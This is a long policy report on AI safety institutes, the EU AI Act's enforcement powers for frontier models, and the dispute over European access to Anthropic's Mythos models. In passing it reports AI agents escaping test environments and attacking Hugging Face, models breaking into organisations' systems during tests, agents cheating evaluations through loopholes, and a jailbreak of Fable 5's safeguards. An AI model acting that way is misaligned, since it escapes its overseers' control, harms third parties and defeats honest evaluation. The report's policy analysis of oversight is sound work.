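# Proposals for a European AI safety centre and evidence-based requirements for frontier models

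## What is an AI safety institute, and what is a requirement for frontier models?

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain and the United States both set one up in November 2023. The European Union instead passed a binding law, the AI Act of 2024, and made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, responsible for supervising the companies that build the most capable models. Many people argue that the Union still lacks a scientific centre to go with the law, one whose staff could test new models themselves and whose findings companies and other governments would take seriously. The British and American institutes are the two obvious templates for such a centre, but neither has the power to give companies orders.

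A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available or in development at a given time. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes frontier models, which can serve many purposes, from conventional tools, which perform a specific task. This range makes a frontier model harder to test than, say, a medical device with a declared use. The same model may write software, explain chemistry and look for security flaws in a bank's network, and some of its abilities may surprise the people who trained it. The AI Act calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and requires their providers to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

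### Why governments want to test for themselves

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the British government's reasons for creating the institute. Companies did their own safety research, but to no common standard, and most testing of advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, where no outsider could verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge, such as what would count as useful help with a biological weapon, and the department argued that only governments could run them. It made it the institute's mission to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

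Three years on, verifying safety claims is still a problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) says these claims rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors the companies choose. That is an overstatement, since the British and American institutes also test models, but they need the companies' permission. The Commons committee also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

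### The British institute

The British body began in spring 2023 as a taskforce on frontier AI. The government meant it to work as a "startup within government", a phrase used in the Centre for Future Generations' 2024 comparison, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. In November 2023 ministers turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and kept it inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

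The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the institute three jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Its early evaluations were to cover help with cybercrime and weapons, harm to society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and whether a system had abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving operators or making copies of itself. The department said the institute "is not a regulator", would not label any system safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. There is a scientific as well as a political reason not to certify systems as safe, since testers may fail to find the limit of what a model can do. A clean result shows only that the testers found nothing with the methods they used.

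In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The minister told the Commons that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had, and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025). This account is only partly right, because the founding paper had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to evaluate. Security work has become more prominent, however. A government letter, UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*, describes close work with the defence ministry's science laboratory on the dual-use abilities of models, and research with the Home Office on crime.

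In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, split the science department's functions among other ministries and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

AISI still has no legal power to compel a company to hand over a model and depends on developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that this arrangement is now under threat, though they credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee point out that, under a voluntary system, a company can release a new model without letting the institute test it first, keep quiet about incidents, or do nothing when the institute disagrees with it about a model's safety. The committee want a new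 law and a separate regulator with power to delay or prohibit a release, and would leave AISI as the source of technical evidence.

For now, the British government relies on voluntary cooperation from AI companies. In late November 2026, AISI wrote to Burnham that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham responded by asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He also promised to share the institute's expertise with other countries, and the institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

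### The American centre

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It dates from President Biden's executive order on AI and started in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, but the centre's main tasks stayed more or less the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

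CAISI changed its name for a second time in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains that, for now, the order defines the new term as the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The new name alone therefore does not change what the centre tests. CAISI remains the more familiar abbreviation.

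According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* has a mandate based on voluntary agreements with developers and voluntary standards. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, especially in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems and looks for hidden backdoors in them. Another of its tasks is to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The AI Act applies to American companies that sell in Europe, so a European centre would have a scientific partner whose mandate includes resisting foreign rules that Washington considers excessive.

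According to an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the US centre gained and lost a director within days in April 2026, the next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre's findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others expect it to gain prominence and perhaps funding. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed.

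NIST still publishes general guidance. On 16 October, it and two security agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent escapes its controls during training or testing. NIST is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model. But Congress has had to ask about results for named models, the information a regulator or customer would most want.

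The centre also lacks a firm legal basis. A House committee advanced a bill in June to write it into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In the meantime, an administration can change the centre's name, leadership and reporting lines without a vote in Congress, which matters for anyone who wants to copy the American arrangement.

### Measuring, judging and requiring

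People debating AI testing often fail to distinguish between measuring what a model can do, judging whether the resulting risk is acceptable, and imposing a duty on the developer. For example, a test of hacking ability measures what a model can do, but it doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable or what the developer must do about it.

Suppose testers build a copy of a company's network, give a model ordinary hacking tools and a fixed budget of computing time, and let it try fifty times to reach the customer database. If it succeeds twenty times, they have measured a 40% success rate under those conditions. If the attempts are independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 54% because of chance alone. Testers with better tools or more computing time might also measure a higher rate for the same model.

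Whether 40% is too much is a separate question. It depends on how the copy compares with real networks, how many people would misuse the model, what safeguards would hinder them, and how much the same skill helps defenders find vulnerabilities first. Experts can inform all of this, but somebody still has to decide how much expected damage to accept for the model's benefits, which no test can determine.

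Suppose next that a government decides to tolerate the model that scored 40% behind a company's monitored service, but not as a file that anyone can download. Developers are still free to do as they like until a body with legal power imposes a duty. For example, it could rule that a developer may not publish the files of any model that scores above 30% on this test, and that an independent tester must run the test before release.

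The AI Security Institute reports on its website that two leading open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. This measurement is compatible with different policies. One minister might take it as a reason to restrict open releases, and another as a reason to fix vulnerable systems faster.

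The Commons committee would assign each activity to a different body. In the Society for Computers & Law's summary, AISI would supply the evidence, ministers answerable to Parliament would decide what risks society should accept, and a regulator would enforce the limits. Other fields combine these activities. ABC News draws a comparison with the American road safety agency, which crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and also sets the national standards. The distinction is between kinds of question, and one agency can deal with more than one kind, provided it does not present a political choice as a test result.

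### What makes something a requirement

A requirement is a duty with a trigger, an action and a way to check it. For example, one of the committee's recommendations would require the developer of a high-risk system to reassess it (the action) when its capabilities, safeguards or use change materially (the trigger), and would give independent evaluators access to the system, which makes a check possible. But unless somebody defines "materially", perhaps as a given rise in a test score, the developer decides when the duty begins.

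A voluntary commitment can look like a requirement, but a company can withdraw from it. In late September 2026, leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, who called it morally binding. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, they promised internal checks on what their models can do, outside auditors and an independent oversight committee, and have since agreed to appoint the auditors by the end of the year and convene the committee by 31 January 2027. The accord has actions, dates and a check of sorts, but no legal consequence for a company that drops out.

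Official guidance is also voluntary, even when it is worded much like a rule. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the ten American practices of October 2026 include a structured risk assessment before each training run or evaluation, and the work should begin only once the organisation's leadership is satisfied. This practice specifies a trigger and an action, but a company may ignore both.

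A code of practice is a more detailed set of commitments for a whole industry, and it can be linked to the law. Signing the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, for example, is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties and must show compliance by other means.

Technical standards specify how to run a test, what to record and how to report the result. They are normally voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. Laws bind companies whether or not they agree, but are slow to change, so legislators tend to put the broad duty in the law and leave the detail to codes and standards, which are easier to revise. A scientific centre without regulatory powers would mainly influence that detail.

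### What "scientifically grounded" would demand

People who want "evidence-based" or "scientifically grounded" requirements are asking for rules that begin with a stated risk, and don't just cite a test. The risk must be specific enough to test. "Cyber risk" is too vague, but "a person without training uses the model to break into a hospital's network" specifies an attacker, a route and a harm.

The measurement then has to be valid, meaning that the score tracks the stated risk. A model may score well without having the skill by exploiting a loophole in the test, and the American centre has published research on this kind of cheating by AI agents. A test may also bring out too little of what a model can do, a problem that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called the "evaluation-capability gap" in 2023. For the hospital example, the best evidence would probably come from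 an uplift study that compares untrained people who have the model with similar people who do not.

Evaluators have to know and state how uncertain their results are, because a legal threshold of 30% is of little use if the test cannot reliably distinguish 28% from 35%. This includes uncertainty that comes from the method as well as from chance. NIST argues in AI 800-3 that evaluations are statistically sounder when evaluators state which statistical model they use to analyse the results. In the hacking example, this could mean stating whether the fifty attempts count as fifty separate pieces of evidence or as repeats of a few similar tasks.

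Finally, the rule needs a procedure for revision. According to AISI's figures on open-weight models, a rule written in 2025 would have had good evidence for assuming that defenders have at least six months before an open model catches up, but newer models have already made that assumption out of date. The procedure has to specify who will repeat the measurement and who has the authority to change the rule.

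In the European Union these tasks would fall to, or be shared with, bodies that already exist:

- The European Commission is the Union's executive, which proposes laws and oversees how they work in practice.
- The AI Office, which belongs to the Commission's digital directorate, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.
- The Joint Research Centre is the Commission's in-house science service.
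- ENISA is the Union's cybersecurity agency.

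## What powers and expertise does the EU already have?

Unlike the British and American bodies, the European Commission can order the developer of a frontier model to hand over documents, open the model to testing and take it off the market. These powers also apply to companies based outside Europe, because Article 2 of the AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market (reproduced with the latest amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

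### Which models the strictest rules cover

The Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) per token (a fragment of training text). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. A model with twice as many parameters, trained on the same text, would be well over it.

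A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model crosses the threshold, or once it knows that the model will. The provider can argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument.

The main reason to use computing power as a threshold is that it is easy to measure before anyone has tested the model. But developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same computing power, so the Act lets the Commission revise the threshold through secondary legislation as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is very capable or has a significant impact on the EU market for other reasons, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the Act. An annex to the Act lists the evidence to consider, such as test results, the size of the model and its reach, and presumes a high impact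 on the market at 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Reach can be measured by counting customers, but identifying a small, unusually capable model requires testing it.

### From a request for information to a recall

An investigation would normally start with Article 91, which lets the Commission require a provider to send documents and other information showing whether it complies. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office can try a less formal "structured dialogue" before making a request. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes a Commission official who promised to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers even after the new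 powers took effect.

If the documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific advisers. It may appoint independent experts to do the work, and it can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

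Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act is less clear on this. It has no approval step before release, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission's legal position is strongest once a model is on sale in Europe, whereas AISI has tested some models before release.

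Under Article 93, the Commission can order a company to meet the documentation and copyright duties that apply to all general-purpose models, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order a company to reduce a risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level. The Commission therefore cannot issue such an order if the AI Office cannot run or commission a convincing test. The company can also offer to make changes, and the Commission can make that offer binding.

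A recall would work well for a model that a company runs on its own servers, since the company can switch it off. It would be much less effective for an open-weight model, because nobody can retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Mondaq, ignoring a request for information or obstructing an evaluation can also lead to a fine on this scale. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The €15 million limit only applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so the Commission would have to defend its measurements against a company that knows its own model much better than the Commission does.

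Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, expects corrective orders to outnumber major penalties in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until someone can prove it complies could hurt a company more than a single fine.

### When the powers apply

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data* (2025) gives this date for the public summaries of training data, and Article 111 of the Act applies it to the other duties. The later deadline for older models probably matters little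 for frontier risks, because companies replace their best models every few months.

The EU amended the AI Act on 27 July, a week before enforcement began, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit decisions, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

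It also considerably strengthened the AI Office, though mostly in overseeing AI systems, the products people use, rather than the models underneath. European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Office sole charge of systems, such as chatbots, whose provider or another company in the same group also built the underlying model. The Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for several sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, policing, banking and the courts. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, the new arrangement has applied since 2 August 2026.

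For these systems, AI Office staff can enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its employees. National Law Review compares the new powers to those of competition regulators and adds that the Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while an infringement continues. For the company with €20 billion in annual turnover, that is about €2.7 million a day. But staff can enter only premises in the Union, and most frontier developers do their research and keep their computers elsewhere.

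The amending law did less for the AI Office's scientific capacity. It provides for "adequate resources" for the Office but sets no amount, leaving that to the normal budget procedure. Even where the Union has a clear duty to test before release, the Office will not do the testing. When high-risk systems under its supervision need an outside assessment before they go on sale, the law requires the Commission to entrust the tests to notified bodies, the testing organisations that already certify other products.

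### The first enforcement steps

The Commission used its powers within a month of gaining them. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August 2026 that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the same day that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had confirmed the requests. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August must be too late, since Borak's report came three days earlier.

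The EU's requests for information followed a series of incidents involving AI models. In mid-July an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation.

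Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about twenty had received questions about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms. The safety questions covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission also asked how much access companies give external evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations. Virkkunen said the Commission had sent the questions with guidance on how to carry out such evaluations, because the models have become so hard to assess.

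Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The label is confusing because the amended law's rules for AI systems let a company decline to answer a simple request, provided that anything it does send is accurate. Article 91, which covers models, has no such exemption, and Mondaq describes these requests as legally binding.

The Commission has also opened an anonymous whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers and a complaints channel for companies that build products on another company's model, according to Help Net Security. There is also a general complaints tool, but it excludes the duties on general-purpose models, so members of the public cannot use it to complain that a company has assessed a frontier model badly.

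Researchers and civil society groups had urged the Commission to act early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that helped organise their letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission did move early, but it used questionnaires, which mainly reveal what companies already know and are willing to write down. Virkkunen said that when AI companies warn that their products might one day wipe out humanity, it could be part of their marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not release it (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). With its own test results, the Commission could better judge whether such warnings reflect real danger or marketing.

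### The Scientific Panel

The AI Act gives the AI Office a Scientific Panel of independent experts, the closest thing the EU has to a standing scientific authority on frontier models. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has 60 members and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser.

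The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, so a full panel has room for at most 12 people from all other countries, including Britain and the United States. No European country may have more than three members, and each should have at least one if a qualified candidate applies. Expertise in testing frontier models is spread much less evenly across countries than these seats.

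Panel members serve for two years and can be reappointed. They may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish a declaration of interests that also covers their close family. Although independent of the companies, the panel depends on the Commission for its administration. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, jointly run its secretariat, which also checks for conflicts of interest.

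Its strongest instrument is the qualified alert. The panel can send one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Members decide to examine a model. They need no instruction from the AI Office, and if at least three of them ask, the chair can have the secretariat arrange a hearing with outsiders.
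2. If they need a company's documents, the member in charge (the rapporteur) must win the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members out of 60, and then apply to the AI Office. The Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and two contributors see what the company sends.
3. The panel votes. An alert needs a majority of all members, which means 31 out of 60.
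4. The panel sends the alert, with its reasons, through a secure channel.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to deal with it. If the Office asks for more information, the two weeks start only when that information arrives.
6. The Office either closes the alert or begins to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93, after informing the AI Board. If it acts, a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise the Commission on what to do.

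The alert obliges the AI Office to consider a warning, even an unwelcome one. The regulation does not require the office to agree with the warning or to give reasons for closing an alert, but the office must give reasons when it refuses the panel access to a company's documents.

The procedure is also slow for an emergency. The two-week periods alone can add up to 28 days, not counting the vote or the company's time to reply. That delay is acceptable for a risk that builds up over months, but when an agent is already loose on the internet, the companies' own duty to report serious incidents is a better safeguard.

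The scientific panel is a group of advisers with other jobs, not a laboratory. The Commission pays them for tasks the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no pay for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. The Commission may appoint individual members to carry out an Article 92 evaluation, but they would need to be given computers, software and colleagues to work with.

### Where the technical work gets done

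Some of that help could come from inside the Commission. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, one of the Office's six units covers AI safety, and the Office's tasks include developing tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models. The Office employs more than 125 people, but they include lawyers, economists and administrators, and other units promote AI in health care, robotics and industry.

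The Joint Research Centre's European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency opened in 2023 to help enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its work includes examining how a platform's software chooses what users see. The centre also has a place on the AI Board. Its staff have valuable experience investigating companies' software for a regulator, but testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is a different job from finding out why a video platform recommends a certain clip.

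ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reports on threats, helps develop security certificates and supports the national teams that respond to attacks. Under the AI Act's preamble, the Commission should cooperate with it on the cybersecurity of AI systems. ENISA could advise on how badly an AI-assisted attack would damage a hospital's network and which defences to fix first, but the Act gives it no power to test frontier models.

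The AI Office relies on contractors for much of the specialised work. In February 2026 FAR.AI, an American non-profit research organisation, announced that it would lead a three-year project for the Office on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, and three subcontractors provide further expertise in weapons, threat modelling and test engineering. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the consortium will first hold workshops with the AI Office to develop scenarios and risk thresholds. It will then adapt or build tests to fit them, try to get frontier models to give dangerous help, and brief the Commission regularly on new models and methods. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on a separate part of the tender that deals with harmful manipulation.

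The EU has good reasons to buy this expertise. Few people can do the work, many of them would not move to Brussels for a civil service job, and a contract brings in a whole team at once. The order of the tasks also makes sense, because the consortium will define the harm before it chooses the test.

But relying on a contractor has some weaknesses that a permanent centre might avoid. When the contract ends, much of the practical knowledge leaves with the contractor unless the AI Office has enough in-house experts to retain it. The Office also needs such experts to judge the contractor's work. And SaferAI both works for the Office and publicly campaigns for firm enforcement. This doesn't make its work unreliable, but a company facing an order under Article 93 would raise it in court.

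### How the EU compares with the British institute

| Function | European Union | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining documents | The Commission can demand them and fine a provider that refuses | AISI asks, and the company may refuse |
| Testing a model | The AI Office can demand access, most clearly once the model is on the EU market | AISI tests by agreement, in some cases before release |
| Learning about incidents | Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents | Companies decide what to tell AISI |
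| Ordering changes or a withdrawal | The Commission can do both | AISI can do neither |
| Chemical and biological risks | A consortium does much of the work under a three-year contract | AISI evaluates these abilities itself and works with the defence ministry's science laboratory |
| Research on safety and testing | The AI Office shares it with the Joint Research Centre and contractors | AISI does basic research with its own staff |

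On paper, the EU has a large advantage over AISI if a developer stops cooperating. AISI can only test what is publicly available and complain to ministers. The Commission could respond with a binding request, then an evaluation, then a fine.

In practice, the AI Office's power to access models depends on having people who can use that access. Suppose a company complies at once and opens a new model to the AI Office for two weeks. A team that tested the previous model a few months earlier will have its tools ready, know which prompts and software got the best performance last time, and notice if the new model behaves oddly. AISI has built up that experience since 2023. The AI Office would have to assemble a team from its safety unit, its contractors and perhaps some panel members, and the two weeks might be over before they agreed on a method.

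The EU would also have difficulty getting the classified knowledge that some weapons tests need. AISI can ask the defence ministry for it, whereas the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The Commission has its own rules for handling classified documents, but it has no weapons laboratory and would have to persuade national governments to share knowledge from their laboratories.

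According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission said in September that it was building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. These environments would give the AI Office a safe place to run a frontier model, but it would still have to find people to design the tests and interpret the results.

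## What did the dispute over access to Claude Mythos show about Europe's capacity?

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, and kept it off general sale. Britain's institute published the results of its own tests six days later. The first EU body able to test a Mythos model was ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, rather than the AI Office, and it had to wait until September.

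### From the announcement to the first European tests

Anthropic first shared the model with 12 large American technology companies and about 40 other organisations through Project Glasswing, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The participants were to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had equally good tools. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's plan to release models of this class more widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Outside the United States, only AISI received early access, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026).

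The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model could complete a simulated attack on a company network, which no earlier model had done. Two days later, the British government wrote to business leaders about the danger and how to prepare for it (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*). Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model. Only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

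By 11 May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without result. OpenAI had already offered the EU its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, without being pressed. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission had been trying to get access to Mythos for weeks (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). But when a journalist at a briefing asked whether it had requested access, he avoided the question (The Decoder, *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Commission had also not decided whether ENISA, the AI Office or its digital directorate should receive OpenAI's model. Two days after the briefing, AISI published tests of a second, stronger version of Mythos (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

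In late May, after a meeting in San Francisco, Anthropic offered ENISA access to Claude Mythos. The Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June, but it and Anthropic still had to agree on terms, including what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, and gave existing partners Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)).

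Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it believed the reason was a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. It argued that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. This account is Anthropic's, and the government did not publish the order.

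The restriction lasted less than three weeks for most users. On 30 June the US government let a limited group of American government bodies and Glasswing participants use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. But foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained unsettled, and talks with ENISA over the type and scope of its access dragged on (Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026)). On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

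| Model | UK AISI | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Published tests within six days | No access |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Tested Fable's safeguards before release | ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | No access at release | No access at release |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | Tested it before release | ENISA had access within about a week |

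### Why the EU had to wait

The most common explanation is that Europe had no institution that could deal with Anthropic as a technical equal. The Decoder notes that Anthropic had signed the EU's Code of Practice and was in regular contact with the AI Office, so it was not refusing to deal with Brussels. AISI had £100 million in public funding, more than 100 technical staff and a record of testing at least 16 models, while the AI Office had been struggling to hire. Its lead scientific adviser post, which Alessandro Abate now holds, was still empty in April. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Schaefer, called the Office "an unknown quantity" and suggested that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy.

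This explanation fits April well but the later months less well. In May, OpenAI offered its model to the same European institutions, with the same staff. Anthropic made its own offer seven weeks after the announcement, too soon for the EU to have built much new expertise. In September, AISI could not get access to Mythos 5.1 despite its experience. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

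The EU's legal position was also weak in the spring. The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August, and Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU was sidelined because Mythos was not on the European market. Her reading can be disputed, because the Commission's guidelines count even internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service in the EU. Farrell also argues that the Act covers models from the training stage if their developers plan to sell them in the EU. But Anthropic had said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, so the Commission would have had trouble proving such a plan.

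The timing suggests that the new enforcement powers may have helped produce the September agreement. ENISA got access less than six weeks after enforcement began, and the Commission had said it would seek access to models if necessary. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* describes the tests as one of the first examples of the AI Act at work and cites Article 55, but that article sets out the companies' duties, and the power to evaluate a model is in Article 92. The Commission credited "constructive engagement" and never announced an evaluation under the Act. Thirty members of the European Parliament had also called for ENISA to get access, so the threat of enforcement was only one of several pressures on Anthropic.

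The powers also did not help with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic supplied it only to American organisations, so it was probably never placed on the EU market. The Act's reach is still disputed. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, experts doubt that the Act covers accidents in tests before a model's release, but a Commission representative argues that it can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market.

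Anthropic's own reasons also mattered. A model that can break into networks becomes more dangerous with every organisation that has access to it, since any of them could be hacked or have a disloyal employee. When Politico asked how the Commission would protect such a model, Regnier promised only to take the necessary precautions. The evidence for a commercial motive is weaker. American officials reportedly worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more organisations, which would have given it a reason to favour its most valuable partners, but the company said "Compute is not a constraint" (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)). OpenAI's offer shows that a company in much the same position could choose differently.

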